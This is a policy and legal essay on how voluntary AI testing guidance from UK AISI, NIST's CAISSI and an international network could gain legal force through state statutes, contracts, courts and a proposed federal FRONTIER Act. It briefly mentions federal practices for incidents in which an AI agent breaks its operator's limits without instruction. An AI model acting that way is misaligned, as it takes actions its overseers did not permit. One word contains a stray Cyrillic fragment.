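# How Nonbinding Guidance from Government AI Institutes Could Become Legally Binding

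## What AI institutes publish, and what it means for guidance to bind

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and publish technical guidance on how to test and manage them. A company can ignore this guidance without breaking any law. But technical guidance in other fields has often gained legal force, sometimes long after it was written. Legislatures copy it into statutes, government buyers write it into contracts, judges use it to work out what a careful company would have done, and states occasionally agree by treaty to follow it. Something similar has begun to happen with AI, though unevenly, and some attempts have failed.

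Britain set up the first AI institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary standards and guidance. The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's news pages, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the end of September 2026 President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), and soon afterwards the centre became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the full name and the mandate, which covers guidelines, help for industry with voluntary standards, voluntary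 agreements with developers, and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The mandate doesn't let the centre order companies to do anything, but it does charge the centre with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISSI would therefore presumably object if another government made the guidelines and standards it helps to write compulsory for American firms.

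Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network is not based on a treaty. It now concentrates on the science of measuring what AI systems can do. Members have their own reasons for taking part, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes countering authoritarian influence among the American ones. Workshops in San Diego in December 2025 led to the eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By July 2026, when the members met in Seoul, they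 had completed a first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises more guidance, particularly on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### What the guidance looks like

On 30 January 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, asked the public to comment on a first draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In an automated evaluation, software grades the answers, often with a second language model as the judge. The draft's three parts cover choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its main readers are technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*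 gives the aim as "voluntary adoption", and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also describes the practices as voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version, and the Network was still citing the draft in July.

In early 2026, NIST was still asking commenters which of the practices in its own text were existing best practice and which were only emerging. That difference will matter a good deal to a judge deciding whether a company was careless.

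The July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*, covers much of the same material for a narrower readership. It is for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models other people built. Some of them assess models for governments and businesses, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. Nearly every recommendation in *Best Practice* takes the form "evaluators should".

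Before a final test, evaluators usually reword prompts and adjust settings to bring out what a model can do. In a typical recommendation, the Network advises them to do this on one part of the questions and take the final score from another part, which they have not looked at. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a separate handful, perhaps two to five, for first experiments by hand. Without the split, the score partly measures how well the evaluator has fitted the prompt to those particular questions. The Network also recommends that evaluators who use a language model as the judge check its grades against human grades on a representative sample.

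The Network also wants evaluators to report how uncertain their results are, for instance with a standard error or a confidence interval. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side, from about 50% to 70%, so a second model that scores 66% may well be no better. With 1,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about three points either side, and a six-point gap is some evidence that the second model is better. The institutes report uncertainty in their own work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart with 95% confidence intervals around the models' success rates at exploiting software flaws.

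Splitting the questions makes the final score less certain because fewer questions count toward it. If an evaluator has 200 questions and keeps a quarter of them for the final score, that leaves 50, and at 60% correct the uncertainty interval widens to nearly 14 points either side. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb in a footnote, so evaluators with few questions can keep a different share, which they could not do if a legal rule required "20–30%".

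The document contains neither a claim to legal authority nor a disclaimer of it. The closest it comes to law is another footnote, about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. The document's scope excludes the interpretation of results, red-team tests (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses), most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of how much a model improves its users' ability to carry out a task. So a law that made the whole document compulsory would require people to measure carefully, but it would not require anyone to hold back a model because of the results.

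CAISSI's more recent texts are closer to what legislators debate. In October 2026 it joined two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. One of the ten in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is to notify the government. Making that practice mandatory and setting a deadline would turn it into a reporting law. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, followed a month later and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

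### Five degrees of binding force

A text binds someone when ignoring it has a legal consequence for them. These consequences range from slight to severe, and ignoring the advice to report uncertainty could come to have any of them.

Guidance binds most weakly when it is used as evidence in court. In a negligence suit, the court compares what the defendant did with the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position. Either side may cite published guidance to show what that standard required, and the court can give it a lot of weight or hardly any. For example, a bank might buy a fraud-detection model based on a test score reported without a margin of error, then lose money when the model does much worse in use. The bank could cite the Network's document as evidence that a careful tester would have reported the margin of error.

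A safe harbour goes further by protecting those who follow a named document from some or all liability, without requiring anyone to follow it. Similarly, under a presumption of conformity, a regulator treats those who follow a recognised standard as complying with the law unless somebody shows otherwise. If a statute gave AI 800-2 either status, a developer that reported its results with confidence intervals would have that part of its defence ready, while one that published only scores would have to persuade the regulator or the court some other way. Developers would remain free to take the second route, but their lawyers would probably advise against it.

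Guidance can also become a condition of a contract, a licence or a payment. It then binds only those who want the money or the permission. For example, a government department could refuse to pay for a model until the supplier's test report gave a confidence interval for every score.

A company can escape a direct statutory duty only by leaving the business or the jurisdiction. The legislature requires the conduct, usually on penalty of a fine, whether or not the company signed anything or anyone was harmed. The duty would probably apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models; several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations. If a statute required developers to report the uncertainty in their safety scores, a frontier developer that published a score without it would break the law on the day of publication.

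A treaty binds states, so governments that joined one on AI testing would owe one another a duty to make sure that developers in their countries reported uncertainty. Most would need domestic law to pass that duty on to companies. Treaties belong at the strong end because a state cannot repeal one by itself, as it can a statute. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government may not use its own domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

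This ranking reflects legal form and is a poor guide to how much a text changes behavior. Many treaties have no court to enforce them. A firm that depends on government contracts will fear losing them more than a modest fine, and a large negligence award can cost more than either.

### How an outside text gets into a law

Lawmakers can copy the wording of a technical document into a law, or they can make the document part of the law by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. One line of statute can bring in hundreds of pages this way. Contracts can also incorporate documents by reference.

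Anyone drafting a law that refers to a NIST document, as some US state laws do with the AI Risk Management Framework, has to decide what happens when the document changes. A static reference adopts one specific edition, while a dynamic reference adopts whichever edition is latest. A static reference to AI 800-2 today would hold people to a first draft that NIST asked the public to correct, and because AI changes quickly, even a good edition could be out of date within a year or two. A dynamic reference would stay current, but it would let NIST, which answers to the commerce secretary, change people's legal duties by posting a new edition, without a vote in any legislature. Some US state courts have treated such arrangements as an unconstitutional delegation of lawmaking power. US federal agencies must use static references when they write regulations, because the rules of the Office of the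 Federal Register limit an incorporation to the approved edition and exclude later revisions.

NIST, NSA and CISA rely throughout their October practices on older NIST documents, which they cite by edition: version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework and the third revision of a guide to incident response. A law that incorporated the practices would arguably incorporate those editions too, and might keep them in force after NIST had replaced them.

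The wording of guidance also leaves room for judgement, often on purpose. The Network asks for "appropriate" uncertainty quantification, gives three methods as examples, and says that nobody has settled which steps an evaluator short of money should prioritize. Evaluators can work with that, but a company facing a fine and the regulator imposing it both want to know exactly which method is acceptable. So somebody usually has to rewrite the text before it becomes law. The rewrite may keep most of the technical content or almost none of it.

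Four questions therefore matter in any case where guidance became binding, or nearly did. Who made it binding: a legislature, a regulator, a purchasing department, a judge or an insurer? Whom does it bind, given that the people who must obey may not be the readers it was written for? What is the penalty for ignoring it? How much of the original text was kept?

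## US state laws that refer to NIST's AI framework

When US state legislatures cite NIST on AI, they usually cite its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is older than CAISI and comes from a different part of the agency. In 2020, Congress told NIST to write the framework, and NIST released it in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibilities, works out where people will use a system and what could go wrong, tests for those problems, and addresses them. NIST intended the framework to be voluntary and to suit organisations of every size and sector.

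In July 2024, NIST added the Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework for systems that produce content such as text and images, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The Profile describes twelve kinds of risk, including confidently stated falsehoods and assistance with chemical weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. Neither the framework nor the Profile sets a test that an organisation can pass or fail, which is fine for advice but makes them awkward to use in a statute.

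NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, and no new edition seems to have appeared since. So where a law refers to the latest edition, that is still the 2023 framework or the 2024 Profile.

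### Ohio's 2018 security law

State legislators already had a model for using NIST documents in this way. In 2018, according to LexisNexis, Ohio became the first state to reward companies for good cybersecurity instead of punishing them for departing from a particular framework. Suppose hackers steal personal data from an Ohio retailer, and its customers sue in tort (for a civil wrong such as negligence), alleging that its security was unreasonable. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the retailer has an affirmative defence if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. This defence defeats the claim even if the customers' allegations are true, but the retailer must prove that the defence applies.

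The recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, several other NIST publications and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Businesses under federal security rules, such as those for health data, can rely on those rules. A business must have followed its written programme as well as created it. What the statute requires depends on the business's size, the cost and the sensitivity of the data, so a small shop can do less than a national chain. The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract.

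Ohio used a dynamic reference, so a programme must conform to the current version of the framework. But the legislature gave companies a year to conform after the publisher issues a final revision.

How much protection the defence gives in practice is unclear. Counsel Stack, a legal research service, lists two 2025 decisions beside its copy of the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018): *Giddings v. CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services*, from a federal court, and *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Commission*, from the Ohio Court of Claims. The listing is not evidence that either court accepted the defence or that either case depended on it.

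### Colorado's duty and defence

Colorado was the first state to do something similar for AI, and its 2024 act went well beyond Ohio's. The act targeted algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the act required deployers, the companies that use AI systems for these decisions, to run a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. It also gave developers and deployers that followed one of these frameworks an affirmative defence against the attorney general, provided they had found and fixed the violation.

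So a deployer that ignored every recognised framework would have broken the law even if its software had treated everyone fairly. No other state has given NIST's AI advice as much force in a general AI law. But Colorado's act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, doesn't mention NIST, ISO or any risk management framework, and it contains no defence for following one. From 1 January 2027, developers must instead tell deployers their systems' intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. If an automated system helps a deployer turn someone down for a job or a loan, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. NIST would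 recommend much of this too, but because the statute sets out the duties itself, a new edition of NIST's framework can't change them. Parties to lawsuits in Colorado may still cite the framework as evidence of reasonable care.

### Texas's defence

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has been in force since 1 January 2026. It reaches far beyond frontier developers, because anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there can be liable. Its prohibitions are fairly narrow, though, and most depend on intent. For example, a company may not build a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves.

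Under Chapter 552 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix it. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

Lawyers disagree about what the Texas defence covers. DLA Piper (2025) present it as a free-standing safe harbour for any defendant that "substantially" complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework, and Fryc describes it in much the same way. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, treat it as protection for companies that discover their own violations. Their reading fits the wording better. The statute protects a defendant that "discovers a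 violation" through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review process, and the clause about the Profile applies only to internal review.

On this reading, the Profile matters much less than most summaries suggest, because a company that finds the problem by red-team testing has a defence even if nobody there has read a NIST document. Since most of the prohibitions require intent, a company will seldom discover its own violation unless an employee did something without management's knowledge. No court appears to have ruled on the defence yet, so courts could still adopt DLA Piper's reading, which would give the clause more effect.

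### California's disclosure rule, and its opening for federal guidance

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) addresses catastrophic risks and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish its own safety framework, which must include how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 doesn't name NIST, and a company might be able to satisfy this clause by explaining that it had adopted very few of these standards and practices.

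But the company must also comply with whatever it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework to give confidence intervals for every safety score, as the Network recommends, that promise makes the recommendation binding on the developer. The developer can drop the promise by changing the framework, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious legal department may well respond by promising less in the first place.

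Other states have borrowed from these designs:

- New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, makes developers disclose how they "handle" outside standards, according to Fryc.
- In Illinois, two frontier bills from 2026, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would make companies implement a framework that incorporates or considers such standards, where California only requires them to describe their approach.
- Montana's SB 212 requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.

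A less noticed clause in SB 53, on incident reports, could turn federal guidance into a duty more directly. Ordinarily, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the Office may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as an alternative. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the document's standards, and violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. The document could therefore bind that developer in California even if it remains voluntary in every other state.

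To qualify, the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would probably not qualify in their current form, although they recommend notifying the government. They cover only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told an agent to take, while California's definition also covers thefts of a model's weights by outsiders that result in death or injury. The federal definition is broader in one respect, because an agent can cause a control incident without hurting anyone.

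Later guidance might come closer to meeting SB 53's test. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists areas for future work that include updating the agency's incident response guidelines and exploring new resources for model developers. If NIST wanted companies to be able to use one set of reporting rules in California and Washington, it could write the next document with that test in mind.

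### A Texas lawsuit after NIST rewrites the Profile

Dynamic reference is easiest to understand from a defendant's position. Suppose a company in Austin sells a language model that reads rental applications and recommends tenants. In December 2026, an employee deliberately sets it to mark down applicants of one religion. On 1 February 2027, NIST publishes a rewritten Profile. On 1 March, the company discovers what the employee did through an internal review designed around the Profile's 2024 edition.

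The attorney general notifies the company, waits 60 days and sues. He argues that the violations cannot be cured because forty applicants have already lost their flats. If the court agrees, attributes the employee's intent to the company and counts each applicant as a separate violation, the penalty will be between $3.2 million and $8 million.

To use the defence, the company would have to show that its internal review discovered the violation and that it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Profile. Ohio would have given it a year to adapt to a revised framework, but Texas provides no grace period. The Texas statute also does not specify which date determines the most recent version. If the date of the employee's act counts, the 2024 edition applies and the company is in a good position. If the date of discovery counts, the company had one month to rebuild its review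 process. The present tense of "complies" might even mean that the date of the trial counts.

The company has ways around the problem. It could argue that a programme built on the old edition still complies "substantially" with the new one, which would be hard to refute because the Profile is a list of suggestions. It could show that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, since the statute accepts other recognised frameworks. Or it could show that a red-team test had found the bias first, in which case the Profile wouldn't matter.

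Even so, NIST's staff, perhaps on instructions from the White House, changed the company's legal position on 1 February without any action by Texas legislators. If NIST added more bias testing to the new Profile, the defence would become harder to use. If NIST instead cut the Profile's material on harmful bias, as it might if it applied the Action Plan's instructions there too, companies could drop some of their bias tests and still keep their defence in a discrimination suit.

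A new title could also cause trouble, now that federal agencies have to call AI "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the September order doesn't change existing legal definitions, but the Texas statute identifies the Profile by its full title, which contains "Artificial Intelligence" twice. A court would probably treat a renamed edition as the same document, but the Austin company would have an incentive to argue otherwise.

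### Can a legislature hand this power to NIST?

State courts have disagreed on whether this unconstitutionally delegates lawmaking power. In *State v. Dougall* (1977), the Washington Supreme Court considered a drug law under which a substance newly controlled by the federal government also became controlled in Washington unless a state board objected. The court held that the legislature could not adopt future federal decisions in this way.

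*Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003) is closer to the Texas clause. A Michigan statute protected drug makers from product liability suits over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The plaintiffs argued that this let a federal agency decide Michigan cases. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the statute, reasoning that the FDA approves drugs for its own purposes and that the legislature had only attached a consequence to a decision with independent significance. Defenders of the Texas clause could say the same of the Profile, which NIST wrote for the whole country without Texas penalties in mind. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA either approves a drug or doesn't, whereas somebody has to decide what complying with the Profile means.

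They could also point out that Texas doesn't order anyone to follow the Profile. A new edition can at most remove one way of avoiding a civil penalty, leaving the others in place, whereas in *Dougall* a federal decision could make someone a criminal. This seems to me the strongest answer.

The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every other year, so a new edition that legislators dislike could apply for a long time before they voted on it. This makes another common reply, that the legislature can always amend the law, weaker in Texas than elsewhere.

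The alternative frameworks create their own difficulty, however, because ISO is a private organisation and Texas courts are more suspicious of grants of power to private bodies than to public ones. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a grant of power to a foundation run by cotton growers. Its test included whether a public body could review the private body's decisions and whether the private body had a financial interest in them. ISO has no power to tax or punish anybody in Texas, so the clause would probably survive, but this is less certain for ISO than for NIST.

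Few people have a reason to bring such a case. A defendant that wants the protection won't challenge the clause that provides it, and the attorney general would normally defend a Texas statute. The most likely challenger is a company like the one in Austin, which complied with the old edition but not the new one. It could argue that the legislature had the power to adopt only the Profile that existed when it voted in 2025. If the court agreed, it might treat the dynamic reference as a static one, and the 2024 Profile would still apply in Texas until the legislature chose another.

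California's incident-reporting clause largely avoids the problem. A state agency has to designate the federal document by regulation, and must revoke the designation if the document no longer meets the legislature's conditions. If the federal government weakened its guidance, California's own deadlines would apply again. If it made the guidance stricter, developers would have to meet the stricter version, but a developer could withdraw its declaration and go back to the state's rules. New York's S 1169, one of the bills that Fryc discusses, would similarly let the state attorney general decide which standards other than NIST's count. Arrangements like these require an official to read the new editions, but that is a modest burden, and it keeps the decision inside the state.

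### Federal pressure on the state laws

These state laws also face opposition from the federal government, which publishes the framework that some of them cite. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in particular. Elon Musk's company xAI later sued to stop the 2024 Colorado act, and the Justice Department intervened against the state.

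A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler report, and the legislature passed the replacement within weeks. The order criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, not the reference to NIST, but the NIST provisions disappeared with the rest of the 2024 act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that xAI's suit was still pending and could delay the new law as well.

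An executive order alone can't override a state statute, but Congress can. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would preempt some state rules. SB 53 already provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

In Texas the pressure is partly financial. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act in June 2025, Congress was considering a provision that would have denied federal broadband money to states that regulated AI, and Texas's allocation was $3.3 billion. The Senate later dropped the provision. But in a signing statement, which GovTech quotes, Abbott had already told state agencies that if federal law ever barred them from enforcing AI rules, they should take whatever action was necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

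## Voluntary federal frameworks in the United States and the bills that would replace them

In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary framework of seven principles for handling personal data. The administration expected companies, consumer groups and officials to work out codes of conduct based on the principles, and Obama promised to work with Congress to put them into law. In 2015 his administration released a draft statute that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would have enforced. Companies that followed an FTC-approved code would have had a safe harbour. No member of Congress introduced the draft.

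Liu (2026) reports in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that industry thought the draft would hold back innovation. Advocacy groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Watchdog, thought it was full of loopholes and objected that it preempted stronger state laws. Liu attributes the failure mainly to the government's lack of leverage over internet companies. It was not an important customer and did not fund them, so it could not make the principles compulsory without Congress.

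That explains why the principles needed a statute, but the criticism better explains why they never got one. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2015, so a Democratic president's bill would have struggled anyway. But introducing a bill takes only one sponsor, and no Democrat came forward either. Preemption probably hurt the draft most, because it lost the administration the support of groups that would normally lobby for a privacy law. The main AI bills of 2026 would also preempt state laws.

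### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he gave the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. It measures a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Trump also asked developers to let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before releasing them even to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

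Developers can decline. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or government permits for developing AI models, according to Liu.

NIST has a small role. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the agencies working on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, but not among those responsible for the benchmark. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release.

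Some people expect the order to become binding in practice. Liu compares it to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which also began as voluntary advice, and points out that the government buys a lot of AI, which gives it leverage it lacked over privacy. As soon as Trump signed the order, policy groups called on Congress to make the review mandatory. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers aware of this may hesitate to refuse a review, even though it is officially voluntary.

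Others call the order toothless. It sets no penalty for developers that stay out, does not define a covered model and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Any president can also revoke an executive order. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it on the day he returned to office.

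The sceptics are right about the order's legal force. In practice, though, early access seems much more likely than the benchmark to become binding. A state legislature or a large customer could copy the 30-day window in a sentence. Because the benchmark is classified, nobody outside the government can copy it, and a plaintiff could hardly show a jury that a company had fallen short of it. Ohio was able to base its 2018 security law on the Cybersecurity Framework because any business could read the framework.

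### Why agencies cannot simply enforce guidance

Under US administrative law, a federal agency can turn technical advice into a binding rule only if Congress has given it the power to make such rules. The agency must also normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires it to publish a proposed rule, invite and consider comments, and publish a final rule with an explanation. The result is called a legislative rule and has the force of law.

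The Administrative Procedure Act exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from its notice-and-comment procedure, and most guidance falls into one of those categories. The exemption lets agencies give advice quickly, but an agency cannot punish a company merely for departing from that advice. It has to show that the company broke a statute or a legislative rule.

The final version of NIST's AI 800-2 will still be advice, because Congress has not given NIST the power to impose testing rules on AI developers. NIST took comments on the draft for two months, much as an agency does in rulemaking, but asking for comments does not by itself make guidance binding.

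Agencies sometimes try to get the effect of a rule without following the procedure for making one. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC considered an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) document on permits for factories and power stations. An existing EPA regulation covered emissions monitoring. In the document, the EPA told state permit officials to review whether the monitoring in existing standards was good enough and to require more where it was not. Power companies and trade associations sued. The EPA replied that the document was only guidance and pointed to a closing paragraph that said so.

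The court looked at how the EPA used the document and gave the disclaimer little weight. If an agency bases enforcement on a document, or leads companies and state officials to believe that it will reject permits that don't comply, the document is binding "for all practical purposes". The EPA had in effect amended its regulation without notice and comment, so the court set the guidance aside.

Suppose a regulator with power over frontier developers posts the Network's *Best Practice* on its website, labels it voluntary, and then rejects every safety report that lacks confidence intervals. A developer could challenge a rejection under *Appalachian Power* and would have a good chance of winning. The regulator would be much less likely to lose if it treated a missing interval as a reason to ask questions and sometimes accepted the answers.

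This doctrine still allows a lot of informal pressure. Courts generally review only final agency actions with legal consequences, so a developer may have nothing to challenge if an official only hints at trouble. A company that will soon need the agency's cooperation may also prefer to add the confidence intervals than object. The doctrine doesn't restrain Congress, which can attach legal consequences to guidance by statute.

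### Where guidance would enter the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to replace voluntary federal frameworks with law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) mentions neither NIST nor CAISI, so their guidance would have to enter the law through general phrases such as "best practices". A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would do most of the interpreting.

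The heaviest duties depend on a developer's size. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

**Minimum requirements for frameworks.** Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under section 3(b), the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Section 3(a) requires notice and comment for every regulation under the act, which addresses the problem in *Appalachian Power*. The Under Secretary would not have to use existing guidance, but a new office with six months to finish a rule would probably start from texts NIST and the Network had already written.

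The fines in section 4 are for violations of that section, but it doesn't expressly require frameworks to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the frameworks as conforming to those requirements. A court would probably agree, since the requirements would otherwise be pointless, but a developer facing a large fine would still argue that section 4 doesn't require compliance with them.

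**Assessments.** Section 3(c) offers the clearest way for guidance to influence binding requirements. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for outside assessments of very large developers, "taking into account relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The Under Secretary would have to consider published advice but could решject it. For example, an Under Secretary who read the Network's advice on confidence intervals and gave reasons for rejecting it would have a strong legal defense. Ignoring the subject altogether would invite a lawsuit, because courts can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency failed to consider something that Congress told it to consider.

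**Developers' own use of accepted methods.** Section 4(a) would require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. This clause would work much like the similar one in California's SB 53. Older texts are more likely to count as "widely-accepted", so NIST's 2023 framework probably qualifies, while a first draft like AI 800-2 probably doesn't.

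Section 4(c) adds an annual audit of whether the developer followed its framework. The auditor must use "generally accepted" auditing practices, but few exist yet for AI safety. The first institute to publish credible ones could considerably influence these audits.

**Licensed verifiers.** Section 5 requires very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier assesses whether a developer's promises and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. If a verifier put the Network's 70–80% and 20–30% split in its plan and then ignored it, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if the departure materially impaired its work. The Network's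 rule of thumb would then bind that verifier, because the verifier chose it and the Under Secretary approved it.

The verifier's advice would be less binding on the developer. A very large developer must describe how it will implement the recommended corrections, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. But the bill sets no specific fine for failing to carry out a recommendation. The Under Secretary could address this in the licensing regulations, which must cover circumstances "mandating corrective action".

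Violations of section 4 and of most developer duties under section 5 carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and each day counts as a separate violation. Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to giving a confidence interval for every safety score, then publishes a score without one and corrects it 30 days later. The maximum penalty would be about $30 million if a court treated the omission as continuing. Under SB 53, which has no daily multiplier, the maximum would be $1 million for a single violation.

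Two less prominent clauses would give legal effect to texts that never went through notice and comment. Under the first, someone injured in an AI catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct. The verifier would be protected "as a matter of law" if it had met its obligations and followed all applicable regulations, "guidelines, or recommendations" from the Under Secretary, who could change the terms of this safe harbour by posting a new recommendation. Such a change would matter little to most verifiers, because wilful misconduct is very hard to prove.

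The second clause would bind the government. Under section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If he has published relevant methods, he must apply them in a written technical assessment before making the formal finding. He could issue a provisional order without this assessment, but it would ordinarily lapse within 45 days. A developer could ask a court to overturn a final order if he had not applied his published methods. Published guidance would thus protect developers from hasty suspensions, although the secretary could avoid this constraint by not publishing any.

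The bill's preemption clause would displace SB 53's transparency and incident-reporting duties, as well as the provision that lets federal guidance count under that law. Texas's defence would probably survive where it concerns discrimination, because the clause covers only rules about catastrophic risk.

### The June draft and the November revisions

CAISSI had a much larger role in the June version. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have given CAISSI a statutory basis and a director chosen by the commerce secretary. CAISSI would also have written voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, including resistance to attacks and tampering, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would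 have licensed the verifiers too.

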